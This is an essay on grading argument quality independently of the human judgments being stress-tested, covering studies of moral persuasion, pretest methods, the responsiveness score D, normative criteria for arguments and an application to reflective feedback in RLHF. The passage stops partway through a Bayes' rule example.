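# Certifying argument quality independently of the human judgments being stress-tested

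## Why grade a counterargument before using it to test someone's judgment?

In a stress test of a judgment, someone gives their view, reads a counterargument, and then gives their view again. Psychologists use such tests to find out whether reasons change people's moral opinions. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how good the counterargument was, so whoever runs the test must grade the argument without relying on the judgments being tested.

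*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a test of roughly this kind on 730 undergraduates at the University of California, Riverside. Early in the term, the students said whether eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical. Some weeks later, they read a ten-page article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that our enjoyment of meat does not justify the animals' suffering, and they discussed it for fifty minutes in small groups. Among the 518 who answered questionnaires both before and after, the share who agreed that eating such meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%.

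If a student switched after reading Rachels, her two questionnaires don't show why. Perhaps Rachels gave her a good reason and she saw that it was one. That is responsiveness, which means changing one's judgment more often after good arguments than after bad ones. Or perhaps she would have switched after reading almost anything a philosophy course assigned, which is pliability.

Half the students in the study also watched a film with graphic farm footage, which made no detectable difference to their opinions, so the footage probably did not cause the shift. The teaching assistant's example may have contributed. On a scale from −3 to +3, students whose assistant admitted to being vegetarian averaged +0.32 on the meat questions afterwards, against −0.19 for those whose assistant admitted to eating meat. The second group had still moved towards Rachels's view, so the assistant's diet cannot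 explain the whole shift. But nobody in the study read a bad argument for the same conclusion, so we cannot tell how many students would have moved even if the argument had been bad. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran an earlier experiment with the same article, and they say in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* that they do not know which part of the teaching changed what students bought.

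A study of a longer course raises the same question. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) followed 137 students through a semester of moral philosophy at Princeton and compared them with 62 who did not take the course. Views on twelve controversies shifted more among the philosophy students. The shifts were associated with a drop in reported reliance on intuition, while heavier reliance on deliberation was associated with greater confidence and had no detectable link to change. The students may have given up shaky intuitions in response to good arguments, or because they had spent a semester hearing that intuitions are suspect.

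A judgment that survives a counterargument is also hard to interpret. In an interview study, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, using two forms of contraception, and keep it secret. Participants gave an average of nine reasons each for condemning the pair. The experimenter rebutted them all, but most participants still condemned the pair. This may be stubbornness, but *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's book *The Enigma of Reason*, offers a more charitable explanation. Some sound intuitions are hard to put into words, and a person who defers to experts can reasonably suppose that the experts would have an answer. If the rebuttals were poor, participants also had little reason to change their judgment.

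### Considered judgments as feedback for AI systems

People who train AI systems now face a version of this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the annotators' choices express no settled view. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

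One response is to collect people's judgments after they have reflected. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, ask users for a second evaluation once a related event seems to have occurred in their lives. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), participants spent about thirty-five minutes marking lines of reasoning behind an AI's possible answers as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable. Two changed their minds about the ideal answer, and others kept theirs but added reasons or factors. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had a language model guess what a user's verdicts rested on, suggest other features to consider, and invite a reply. In studies with 30 participants, their system predicted people's own labels 9–12% more accurately than a similar system without the reflective dialogue.

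The gain is real, but participants gave those labels after the dialogue, so a dialogue that merely steered them could also have raised the score. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue more generally in *Constructive Alignment* that asking people for their preferences helps to form those preferences, so a designer has to care whether people endorse the resulting values on reflection and whether manipulation produced them. Checking that answers stay the same over time does not settle this, because a stubborn annotator would pass and one who changed their mind after hearing a good argument between sessions would fail. To decide which changes of mind belong in the training data, someone has to judge which of the considerations that prompted them were good.

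### What there is to grade

An argument consists of premises, the claims it starts from, and a conclusion that they are meant to support. One can set out Rachels's case, in outline, like this:

- It is wrong to cause great suffering without a good enough reason.
- Factory farming causes great suffering.
- Enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason.
- So it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat.

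An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. This one is not valid as it stands, because the person eating the meat is not the farmer. It needs a further premise, that buying the meat makes the buyer party to the suffering. Adding that premise makes the argument valid but gives opponents another claim to deny. Any argument can be made valid by adding enough premises.

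Most everyday arguments are not valid, and that doesn't make them worse. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, gives the example of concluding that a drug is safe because trials found no side effects. The conclusion could still be false, but fifty careful trials support it far better than one sloppy trial, even though the argument has the same form in both cases. Arguments like these are usually called cogent when their premises are acceptable, bear on the conclusion, and together give it enough support.

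Argument quality is how well an argument supports its conclusion, while persuasiveness is how much it changes the minds of a given audience. To borrow another of Hahn's examples, having six letters in her name is a poor reason to vote for a candidate. It would still be a poor reason if it persuaded half the electorate. Hahn also points out that logic and probability theory can assess the step from premises to conclusion without establishing that the premises are true. This matters a good deal for moral arguments, because people so often disagree about the premises.

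### The two-by-two design

The meat study lacked a weak argument for comparison. The standard remedy is to randomly assign readers either a strong or a weak counterargument for the same conclusion, then count how many in each group change their judgment. Each reader falls into one of four cells, depending on which argument they read and whether they changed their judgment.

| | Judgment changed | Judgment kept |
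|---|---|---|
| **Strong argument** | Responsive readers land here, and so do pliable ones | Stubbornness, or a good reason the reader cannot voice |
| **Weak argument** | Pliability | Steady readers land here, and so do stubborn ones |

Three of the four cells are ambiguous for any single reader, so the information lies in the comparison of rates. Define the responsiveness score D as the rate of change after strong arguments minus the rate of change after weak ones:

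D = P(change | strong) − P(change | weak)

If 60 of 100 readers change their judgment after a strong argument and 20 of 100 after a weak one, D is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. D is 0 both for a group that changes its judgment after every argument (1 − 1) and for one that never does (0 − 0). Neither group discriminates between strong and weak arguments, but they fail in opposite ways that D alone doesn't show, so an experimenter should report the two rates as well as the difference.

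*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two experiments of this kind, both preregistered repeats of an earlier, smaller one. Czech students read a story of consensual sex between adult siblings, along with either a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. Some had two minutes to think and some had none. The first experiment, with 347 students, found that argument strength had no effect on how acceptable they rated the behaviour. The second, with 717, found a very small effect, which thinking time did not increase.

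The numbers fit two explanations about equally well. These students may have been barely responsive, or the "strong" argument may not have been much better than the "weak" one.

### What wrong grades do to the score

Suppose the true rates are 60% and 20%, as above, but a quarter of the arguments in each group carry the wrong grade. The group labelled strong is now three-quarters strong arguments and one-quarter weak ones, and the rate of change an experimenter sees there is

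0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

In the group labelled weak it is

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%

The observed D is 0.20, half the true value, though the readers are exactly as responsive as before.

The general rule takes two lines. Let s be the true rate of change after strong arguments, w the true rate after weak ones, and e the share of wrong grades in each group. Then

observed D = [(1 − e)s + ew] − [(1 − e)w + es]

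= (1 − 2e)(s − w) = (1 − 2e) × true D

When e is 10%, the observed D is a fifth smaller than the true D. At 50%, the grades are no better than coin tosses, and the observed D is zero however discerning the readers are. Above 50%, the sign flips, and readers who respond to argument quality appear to prefer worse arguments. If the two groups have different error rates, the true D is multiplied by one minus the sum of those rates.

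A smaller D is also harder to detect. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), a study needs roughly 20 readers per group to tell 60% from 20%, but about 90 to tell 50% from 30%. Sloppy grading can therefore make a study miss a real effect that it would otherwise have been big enough to find.

If we knew e, we could recover the true score by dividing the observed score by (1 − 2e). But to find e, we would have to compare the grades with better ones, and we started with the problem of how to get those better grades.

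The rule also assumes that misgraded arguments change readers' minds as often as other arguments of the same true quality. Random grading errors satisfy this assumption. It fails when the grader is swayed by the same irrelevant features as the readers, and the errors can then inflate the observed D instead of shrinking it. Imagine twenty arguments, ten good and ten bad, with half of each kind vividly written. Readers ignore quality, so their true D is zero, but 60% of them change their minds after a vivid argument and only 20% after a dull one. If the grader mistakes vividness for strength, half the grades are wrong, and by the rule the observed D should also be zero. The experimenter will instead observe a D of 0.40 and wrongly conclude that the readers respond to argument quality.

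This seems to me the more dangerous error.

 Random slips make a study look weaker than it is, and someone may think to check the materials. An inflated score looks like success.

### Three kinds of independence

"Independent" grading can mean at least three things, and a grader may have one kind of independence without the others.

In the simplest form of independence, the graders and the people being tested are different people. If meat-eating students grade Rachels's article themselves, those who reject his conclusion can mark the argument down for that reason, and their refusal to change their minds will then count as steadiness against a weak argument.

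The grade also makes no use of the test's outcome. An experimenter who labels arguments "strong" after seeing which ones changed minds will get a positive D from any group whose reactions vary at all. Dropping a supposedly strong argument from the analysis because it changed nobody's mind is a less obvious form of the same fault. Fixing the grades before the test and keeping to them prevents both.

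Independence of the standard is the hardest to secure. An argument must count as good for some reason other than its acceptance by people like those under test. A pretest, in which a separate sample of readers decides which arguments count as strong, can fail this requirement even when it involves different people and finishes before the test begins. If both samples are too easily swayed by vivid prose, the result is the spurious 0.40 above. Hahn requires a standard for argument quality to have reasons behind it other than the fact that people find certain arguments convincing.

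The meat studies show how far ordinary good practice goes toward an independent standard. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose their topic partly because philosophers who write on it widely agree that the typical North American would do better to eat less factory-farmed meat. They reasoned that good reflection should push students in that direction if it pushed them at all. The philosophers were not the students, and their agreement predated the experiment. It is less clear that this agreement is an independent standard, since it is itself a case of reflective people accepting something. It is also agreement about the conclusion, so it can't be used to tell a good argument for eating less meat from a bad one.

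## Can a pretest show that an argument is strong?

Psychologists who need a strong argument and a weak one usually run a pretest and use readers' reactions to decide which is which, rather than asking philosophers.

The practice spread with the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion that the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the late 1970s and 1980s. In their theory, "elaboration" means thinking carefully about whatever bears on an issue. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, the first chapter of their 1986 book, distinguishes two routes by which a message can change someone's attitude. On the central route, people weigh the arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on something simpler, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of people who agree. The route depends on whether they want to think about the message and whether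 they can. A student who must sit a new exam next year has good reason to read the case for it closely, but may be distracted by a radio. Most reading falls somewhere between the two extremes.

The model predicts that argument quality will matter more to people who are thinking hard than to people who aren't. To test this, Petty and Cacioppo needed strong and weak arguments, which they found using thought-listing. An experimenter asks readers to think carefully about a message and then write down their thoughts. The readers or outside judges sort these thoughts into favourable, unfavourable and neutral. The message counts as strong if most of the thoughts are favourable and weak if most are unfavourable.

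Petty and Cacioppo's notion of an argument depends just as much on the audience. It covers any information that helps people judge what they see as the merits of a proposal. Their example is a cigarette advert that shows a couple riding through mountain scenery above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. Smokers over fifty may care most about tar content, so the list could persuade them by the central route. Teenage smokers may care most about the image the brand gives them, so for them the scenery is relevant information about the product and can be a strong argument for buying it.

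### The exam arguments

Petty and Cacioppo's best-known materials are eighteen short arguments that American universities should introduce a "senior comprehensive exam", a test in their main subject that all students would have to pass to graduate. Nine of the arguments are strong and nine are weak or very weak by the thought-listing standard. Van Enschot-van Dijk, Hustinx and Hoeken (2002) later analyzed each argument in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments*.

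One strong argument is roughly as follows. A scholarship board spent five years studying the effects of such an exam at Duke University. Since Duke introduced it, undergraduates' average grades have risen by 31%, compared with 8% at similar universities without an exam. The exam seems to make students work harder and staff teach better, so other universities could probably expect the same benefits. The weak arguments include the claims that the exam would make students more anxious and that it would lead their parents to support them more.

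Readers evidently liked the Duke argument, but a 31% rise would lift an average grade of 2.7 to more than 3.5 on the usual American 4-point scale. Easier marking could explain that rise about as well as harder work could. A reader who doesn't think of this will list one fewer unfavourable thought, which will raise the argument's score in the pretest.

### True by definition

Many experiments with these materials found that highly involved readers are more persuaded by strong arguments than by weak ones. In a 1990 book that van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues quote, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that nobody needed experiments to find this out. If "strong" means that careful readers react well to an argument, the result is true by definition. No experiment could count against the prediction, because if careful readers failed to prefer the strong arguments, the researchers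 would conclude that the materials were flawed or that the readers hadn't been careful.

A recent paper, *The paradox of argument strength*, examines what happens when a speaker backs up one strong argument with several weak ones. In one experiment the weak arguments added to the effect of the strong one, and in the next they diluted it. The paper suggests that the weak arguments in the first experiment were not weak enough, since readers had rated them only 0.78 points below the strong one, compared with 1.31 points in the second. That may well be right, but when the labels "strong" and "weak" rest on readers' reactions, researchers can explain almost any surprising result in a similar way.

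Taken literally, O'Keefe's charge is slightly overstated. The pretest records one group's thoughts, and the experiment records another group's attitudes. The finding therefore shows that favourable thoughts go with favourable attitudes and that the second group resembles the first. Either could have been false, but neither bears on whether the arguments are good.

Five years later, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, O'Keefe wrote that, compared with the weak exam arguments, the strong ones have evidence that is more relevant to the conclusion, sources with less of a stake in the outcome, and more desirable benefits. O'Keefe thinks the most plausible explanation of the experiments is that people were responding to better arguments. But the research could not yet establish this, because it had no way of telling better arguments from worse ones except by their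 effects on readers.

Defenders of the pretest can reply that it was only ever a tool. In *The effects of structural and grammatical variables on persuasion*, the marketing scholar Charles Areni describes the typical treatment of argument quality in this research as an "expedient methodological tool". Areni is complaining, but the description is also a decent defence. In Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann's *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, undergraduates looked at a magazine advert with either strong or weak arguments for a product and either sports celebrities or ordinary people. The arguments made more difference to students who were highly involved with the product, and the celebrities made more difference to those who were less involved.

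The experimenters wanted to learn about involvement, so they needed two sets of arguments that attentive readers would react to differently, for whatever reason. Where the difference shrank, readers were presumably paying less attention to the arguments. The strong arguments could have been nonsense, so long as attentive readers liked them. The same defence applies to studies of distraction, and to a health agency that pretests anti-smoking adverts before buying airtime. The agency wants to know what will persuade people, and a pretest on similar people is a sensible way to find out.

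The defence fails for a stress test, where the experimenter is asking about the quality of the argument itself. A positive score D, the gap between the rates of change after strong and weak arguments, should mean that people respond to good reasons. If the grades come from a pretest, it means that they respond to whatever the pretest readers liked. The Czech experiments on sibling incest tested whether argument strength had a larger effect among students who had two minutes to think. With grades from a pretest, a larger effect would have shown that those students paid closer attention to the arguments, but not that they were any better at telling a good argument from a bad one.

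### What readers notice

This would matter less if readers' reactions closely followed argument quality, because a pretest would then rate arguments roughly correctly, whatever its definition of "strong".

The eighteen exam arguments all have the same basic form. The exam will have some consequence, the consequence is desirable, and so universities should introduce the exam. Either premise can be wrong, and *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (Areni and Lutz, 1988) distinguishes the two. Argument strength is how probable it is that the exam will have the consequence, and argument valence is how desirable the consequence would be.

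A good argument needs a consequence that is desirable and that the proposal makes much more likely. Suppose a student values a higher starting salary at 10 points and more support from parents at 2. The exam would raise the chance of the higher salary by 5 percentage points and the chance of the extra support by 50. The salary argument is then worth 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 points, and the support argument is worth 2 × 0.50 = 1 point. Someone who thinks only about desirability will prefer the salary argument, and if most pretest readers do the same, researchers will use it in the experiment as the stronger argument.

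When Areni and Lutz asked readers to judge the exam arguments on desirability and probability, the strong arguments were judged better only on desirability. Either the two sets were equally well supported, or the readers missed a difference in support.

Van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues tried to settle this by examining the arguments themselves. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, broke each argument down into its parts and tested each part with the critical questions that a Dutch handbook lists for that type of argument. For instance, the Duke argument attributes the rise in grades to harder work, so the judges asked whether other explanations were plausible. They thought it plausible that students had instead stopped wasting time on irrelevant subjects. They then counted how many answers supported the argument and how many went against it, leaving out neutral answers.

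| Share of answers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| **In the argument's favour** | **89.66%** | **71.41%** |
| on probability | 54.83% | 35.31% |
| on desirability | 34.84% | 36.10% |
| **Against the argument** | **3.10%** | **25.30%** |
| on probability | 2.99% | 14.58% |
| on desirability | 0.00% | 10.73% |

So the pretest had ranked the two sets correctly. The strong arguments also did better on probability, which accounted for their entire lead in favourable answers. Areni and Lutz's readers had apparently missed this. The evidence is limited because the study doesn't report hiding the labels from the judges, and because counting answers gives a small flaw the same weight as a fatal one. Still, the judges' expectations alone can't easily explain a gap of 3% against 25% in unfavourable answers.

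If both findings are right, the pretest ratings were correct partly by luck. Readers noticed how desirable the consequences were, and in these materials the arguments with desirable consequences happened to have better evidence. Petty and Cacioppo had supported the strong arguments with statistics and data, and the weak ones with quotations, opinions and examples.

### Three planted flaws

Van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues then ran an experiment in which desirability stayed the same and only the evidence varied. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read a case for an oral final exam. The exam would start at their own university the following year for half of them, and at Leiden in about ten years for the rest. Within each half, 15 students read strong arguments and 15 read weak ones.

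Every version promised the same three benefits, and the weak version had one flaw in the support for each:

- **Better grades.** The average grade had risen by 34% after the exam came in. The weak version added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period, so the tutorials might have caused the rise.
- **Better teaching.** In the strong version the source was the Ministry of Education. In the weak version it was a teacher in Ghent, who was in effect vouching for their own improvement.
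- **Higher starting salaries.** The strong version cited the universities of Brussels and Leuven, and the weak version a single hotel and catering school.

None of these flaws is subtle. The researchers had also run pilots to see whether readers spotted them, and adjusted the texts where necessary.

After reading, the students spent about three minutes listing their thoughts, sorted the thoughts themselves, and rated the exam on four scales. Students who had read the weak arguments liked the exam no less than those who had read the strong ones, and they listed no fewer favourable thoughts and no more unfavourable ones. This held whether or not the students expected to sit the exam. Of the 302 thoughts listed, 2 mentioned the flaws.

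The result for attitudes is weak evidence by itself. With 15 readers in each group, a study has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about one standard deviation. The attempt to make half the students care more about the exam also barely worked. Those students reported somewhat more involvement than the others, but the difference was significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-sided test. Perhaps more motivated readers would have caught the flaws.

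The count of thoughts is much harder to dismiss. Half the students read the strong version, which had no planted flaws to mention, so a fairer figure might be 2 thoughts in 150, but that is still almost none. Some students may have noticed a flaw and written about something else, but the flaw can't have bothered them much.

Students who would have to sit the exam listed fewer favourable thoughts than students who wouldn't, whichever arguments they had read. Some of them rated the exam as sensible and good but also as unwanted and unpleasant. A thought-listing pretest at Nijmegen would therefore have graded the same text lower if the exam was planned for Nijmegen than if it was planned for Leiden, even though the evidence for the exam's benefits was the same in both cases.

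A larger experiment by some of the same researchers had a similar result. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied the desirability and probability of consequences separately. Texts were more persuasive when the consequences were more desirable, but not when they were more probable, regardless of how involved the readers were. The researchers suggest that weaknesses in probability are harder to see. *Arguing about the likelihood of consequences* (2014) likewise reports that some earlier studies found people more sensitive to desirability than to probability. But in several other experiments, better evidence for a consequence did make people more willing to accept the claim, though by less than a more desirable consequence did.

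A pretest cannot detect a flaw that its readers miss. The Nijmegen experiment used thought-listing, so it in effect pretested its own materials, and by that standard the two versions are equally strong. A researcher selecting materials would probably have rejected them as a failed attempt to vary argument quality. Yet a stress test needs pairs of arguments that differ in quality without readers noticing if it is to expose the readers' weakness.

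Discarding pairs of arguments that readers can't tell apart makes people look more discerning than they are. Suppose a researcher writes ten pairs, each with one good argument and one bad one. In four pairs, readers can see the difference, and 60% change their minds after the good argument against 20% after the bad one. In the other six they can't, and 40% change their minds either way. D, the difference between the two rates, is 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16 over all ten pairs. A pretest will keep only the four pairs that readers can tell apart, so the published D will be 0.40.

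### Weak arguments that point the other way

Pretests can also mislead about weak arguments. Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders, in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020), examined the weak arguments used in actual studies. Some described consequences that were merely less attractive than those in the strong arguments. Others described consequences that were irrelevant to the participants or plainly undesirable. Arguments that describe undesirable consequences work as counterarguments. For example, the claim that an exam will make students more anxious is a poor argument for the exam because it gives a reason not to introduce it.

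Thought-listing will let through "weak arguments" that are really reasons against the proposal, because these produce unfavourable thoughts about the proposal just as bad reasons for it do. The difference matters in a stress test. Suppose 60% of meat-eaters change their judgment after reading a strong argument that eating meat is wrong, and 20% after reading a weak argument for the same conclusion. D, the difference between these proportions, is 0.40. If the weak argument is replaced with the remark that giving up meat would make dinner less enjoyable, perhaps only 5% change their judgment, because the remark gives them a reason to keep eating meat. D rises to 0.55, although the readers are no better at judging arguments.

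Even people who can't judge quality could score fairly well this way, just by noticing which side a consideration favours.

### Asking for a rating

Thought-listing is laborious, and different people may sort the same thoughts differently. In 2011 Zhao and colleagues therefore published a questionnaire, the perceived argument strength scale, which they tested on anti-smoking and anti-drugs adverts. Its nine items cover, among other things, whether the reader had favourable or unfavourable thoughts, whether the arguments were plausible and important, how good they were overall, and whether the message would help the reader's friends to quit smoking. Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken (2022) write in *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength* that scores on the scale agree closely with the results of thought-listing. They say the scale measures how an audience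 evaluates an argument, and they reserve the term "argument quality" for the argument's intrinsic characteristics.

Hornikx and colleagues tested eight of the nine items on 121 people in a Dutch city. They wrote arguments for 24 policy proposals, such as subsidies for eco-friendly washing machines, and varied both the size of the promised benefit and the evidence for it. The claim that the machines save water came from a committee of the European Parliament in one version and from Miele, a washing machine manufacturer, in another.

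On a seven-point scale, arguments with better evidence scored 4.27 on average and those with worse evidence 3.95. People who answer direct questions about an argument seem to catch at least some of the flaws that the Nijmegen students passed over, so a rating scale may well be a better pretest than thought-listing.

The same participants also said how far they agreed with other proposals in the set, so each argument had ratings from some people and agreement scores from others. Average agreement hardly varied with the quality of the argument, staying between 4.80 and 4.92 across all four combinations of benefit and evidence. Yet arguments with higher ratings tended to belong to proposals that won more agreement. The differences the researchers built into the arguments can't explain this, because they barely affected agreement. The ratings probably reflect, in part, how attractive the proposal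 was to begin with. Each average comes from only about five people, so this needs a larger test. If it holds up, the scale would be a poor way to grade arguments on a contested moral question, since raters would give higher marks to arguments for conclusions they already liked.

### What a second sample repairs

Running the pretest on a separate group of people completely solves one problem, which is using the same responses both to label the arguments and to calculate D. Suppose two arguments are equally good, and each would change the minds of half of all readers in the long run. Ten people read each argument, and by chance six change their minds after the first and four after the second. If an experimenter uses these responses to label the first argument strong and the second weak, the same responses will give a D of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, entirely because of noise.

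This happens often. If the labels always follow the results, D will average about 0.18 with ten readers per argument, and still about 0.06 with a hundred. Picking the extremes from a larger batch widens the gap. If 25 people read each of ten equally good arguments, the gap between the most and least successful will average about 0.3.

A fresh sample removes this error. If the labels come from one group's reactions and a different group takes the test, the luck that put an argument ahead in the pretest doesn't affect its results in the test. D will therefore average zero for two equally good arguments, as it should.

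A pretest can mislabel arguments when its readers share a blind spot with the people in the stress test. O'Keefe cites research showing that people give a single example more weight than it deserves compared with a statistical summary of many cases, even when they are thinking carefully. Suppose an experimenter pretests two arguments for a claim about a medicine. One tells the story of a single patient, and the other reports a trial with hundreds. The pretest readers prefer the story, so the experimenter labels it the strong argument. In the stress test, 55% of a new group change their minds after the story and 35% after the trial. D is 0.20, and the experimenter concludes that people respond to good arguments, but with the correct labels D would be −0.20.

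Repeating the pretest with more people from the same population will only make the experimenter more confident in the wrong labels, because a larger sample reduces only random error. Readers with some training in statistics might well rank the trial above the anecdote. But to prefer their ranking to that of ordinary readers, the experimenter must already believe that a trial supports the claim better than an anecdote does, and could have graded the arguments on that basis without a pretest.

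## What standards grade an argument without asking who accepts it?

A normative criterion is a standard for what ought to convince people, justified by something other than what does convince them. For example, a statistician ranks a trial with hundreds of patients above the story of a single recovery because one patient may well recover on a useless drug, but hundreds of treated patients are unlikely to do much better than hundreds of untreated ones unless the drug works. That reason doesn't depend on what anyone finds convincing.

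Hahn argues that intuition cannot be such a standard, even if everyone shares the same intuition. Calling an argument good because people find it good means inferring an "ought" from an "is". She points out that, by the same logic, litter on the street would show that people ought to drop litter.

### Validity

Validity is easy to justify as a standard because valid reasoning from true premises always leads to true conclusions. It also depends only on an argument's form, so two graders who disagree about morality, religion and politics can still check it and get the same answer.

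Validity is an unreliable measure of quality, though, because it excludes some good arguments and admits some worthless ones. Hahn's argument from clean drug trials is invalid, however many trials there were. *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments* (Hoffmann and Catrambone, 2023) repeats an example of a valid argument from the philosophical literature: Pierre and Marie Curie were both physicists, so Marie Curie was a physicist. This argument is worthless because nobody who doubted the conclusion would grant the premise.

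### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises

The philosophers Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair proposed a broader test in a 1977 textbook. A grader asks whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to justify it. Strong arguments from clinical trials can pass this test, as can valid ones. The test is justified by what it means to support a conclusion, since a reason that is false, irrelevant or far too weak doesn't support one.

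The terms "sufficient" and "acceptable" leave open how much support is enough and who must accept the premises. Blair and Johnson later answered that the premises should satisfy a community of model critics who are well informed, reflective, open-minded and alert to objections. But these critics are reflective judges, people whose judgment we take after they have thought carefully, so the grader still has to ask who accepts the argument, or at least its premises.

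### Certifying only bad arguments

Hoffmann and Catrambone think a grader can identify some arguments as objectively bad, meaning that the verdict would not vary among educated people or change over time. They give up on certifying good arguments because many arguments rest on values or background assumptions about which reasonable people disagree. They would leave those arguments to debate.

Their grader works through eight questions:

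1. Is the conclusion clear?
2. Are the premises clear?
3. Is each premise acceptable?
4. Does some reason address each part of the conclusion?
5. Are the reasons relevant?
6. Are they sufficient together?
7. Does the argument have the right structure?
8. Do any of its statements contradict each other?

Grading in this order saves work. If nobody can tell what the conclusion means, weighing the reasons for it is pointless. An unacceptable premise can't help justify anything, so the grader removes it before asking whether the remaining premises are sufficient.

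Hoffmann and Catrambone's main example is the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 argument that the benefits of strong, early action on climate change far outweigh the costs of not acting. An argument for this has to cover what happens both if governments act and if they don't. If it left out either, anyone who understood the conclusion could see the gap. Some critics of Stern's report object instead to deciding the question by costs and benefits at all, and others to the 1.4% rate at which he discounted future costs. Hoffmann and Catrambone don't count either as an objective defect, because informed people can reasonably disagree about both.

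Two coders who applied the criteria reached good to very good agreement, though only after substantial training and under laboratory conditions. Hoffmann also graded 475 arguments by students and found no problem that the eight questions missed. However, he started with six questions and added the other two while grading those same arguments, so the result is limited evidence that the eight questions would catch every problem in new arguments.

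An experimenter could use the list to certify the weak argument but not the strong one. The responsiveness score D needs only a ranking, though, and an experimenter can take a decent argument, remove the trials from a copy, and know which of the two is better without knowing how good the original is. The absolute grade matters for interpreting the result when a reader keeps her judgment after the stronger version, since even that version may be poor.

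### Critical questions

Some graders use a catalogue of argument schemes, which are common patterns of everyday argument. In one scheme, the speaker concludes that something is true because a person in a position to know says it is. Each scheme comes with critical questions. For this one, the grader asks whether the person is in a position to know, is honest, and actually said it. The Dutch reanalysis of Petty and Cacioppo's exam arguments used questions of this kind.

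Each question is justified to the extent that it identifies a way arguments of that type go wrong. The questions are more specific than "Is it sufficient?", so they help a grader find flaws she might otherwise miss. But Hoffmann and Catrambone point out that even the fullest catalogue, which has sixty schemes, or about a hundred counting variants, is incomplete. It has no separate schemes for justifying an action by its results and justifying it by a duty, which is a problem for anyone grading moral arguments. Experts also disagree about which questions belong to which scheme.

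The questions also have no assigned weights. Good answers about an expert's honesty, qualifications and accurate quotation don't make up for the expert never having examined the case at hand.

### Rules for a discussion

Pragma-dialectics, a theory that the Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed from the 1970s onwards, treats an argument as part of a discussion between people who want to resolve a disagreement on its merits. It sets ten rules for such a discussion, and breaking any of them is a fallacy. For instance, neither side may prevent the other from stating or questioning a view, whoever puts forward a view must defend it if asked, and arguments must bear on the view in dispute. Speakers must also choose suitable argument schemes and apply them correctly.

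*Laypeople's Evaluation of Arguments* (Schellens, Šorm and colleagues, 2017) explains that the theory's defenders justify the rules in two stages. The first is to establish problem validity, which means that the rules help people resolve disagreements. Theorists do this by analysis, partly by checking that a discussion that follows the rules contains none of the traditional fallacies. The second is to establish conventional validity, which means that ordinary people would accept the rules, and this requires experiments.

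Van Eemeren and two colleagues ran more than twenty experiments in which participants read short conversations where a speaker either broke a discussion rule or kept to it. Participants almost always judged the rule-breaking move less reasonable, but that doesn't show that they were applying the rules. When the experimenters asked some of them, pupils aged 15 to 17, to explain their judgments, a great many gave no answer.

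Hahn thinks that rules of discussion cannot explain why an argument is bad. On the pragma-dialectical diagnosis, someone who says "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is illegitimately shifting the burden of proof to an opponent. But the argument looks just as weak printed on a page, with no opponent. And the argument that a drug is safe because trials found no side effects has the same form but is legitimate. Hahn thinks the diagnosis reverses cause and effect. The ghost argument fails to shift the burden of proof because it is poor, so something else must explain why it is poor.

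Pragma-dialecticians can reply that problem validity comes first, so they don't infer that the rules are right from people's acceptance of them. They want acceptance as well because rules that one side rejects will not settle a real dispute. They can also deny that the rules ignore content, since a critic who applies the rule about argument schemes may ask whether anyone has looked for side effects and whether the trials would have found them.

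The first reply seems right. The second supports most of Hahn's position, because once the critic has asked whether the trials would have found side effects, the answer determines how good the argument is and the burden of proof adds nothing. The rules are more useful for judging a stress test conducted as a conversation. If an interviewer responds to someone's reasons with ridicule, or keeps changing the subject, an observer can fault the interviewer however good the counterargument is.

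### The likelihood ratio

Trials can be more or less likely to find side effects, and probability theory turns this into a measure of argument strength. Let C be the claim that the drug is safe and e the evidence that a trial reported no side effects. P(C) is how probable the claim was before the trial, known as the prior. P(e | C) is the probability of a clean trial if the drug is safe, and P(e | ¬C) its probability if the drug is not safe. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the claim after the trial:

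P(C | e) = P(e | C) × P(C) / [P(e | C) × P(C) + P(e | ¬C) × P(¬C)]

Suppose a trial reveals a harmful drug's side effects half the time and never reports any for a safe drug. Then P(e | C) is 1 and P(e | ¬C) is 0.5. With a prior of 0.5, the rule gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67.

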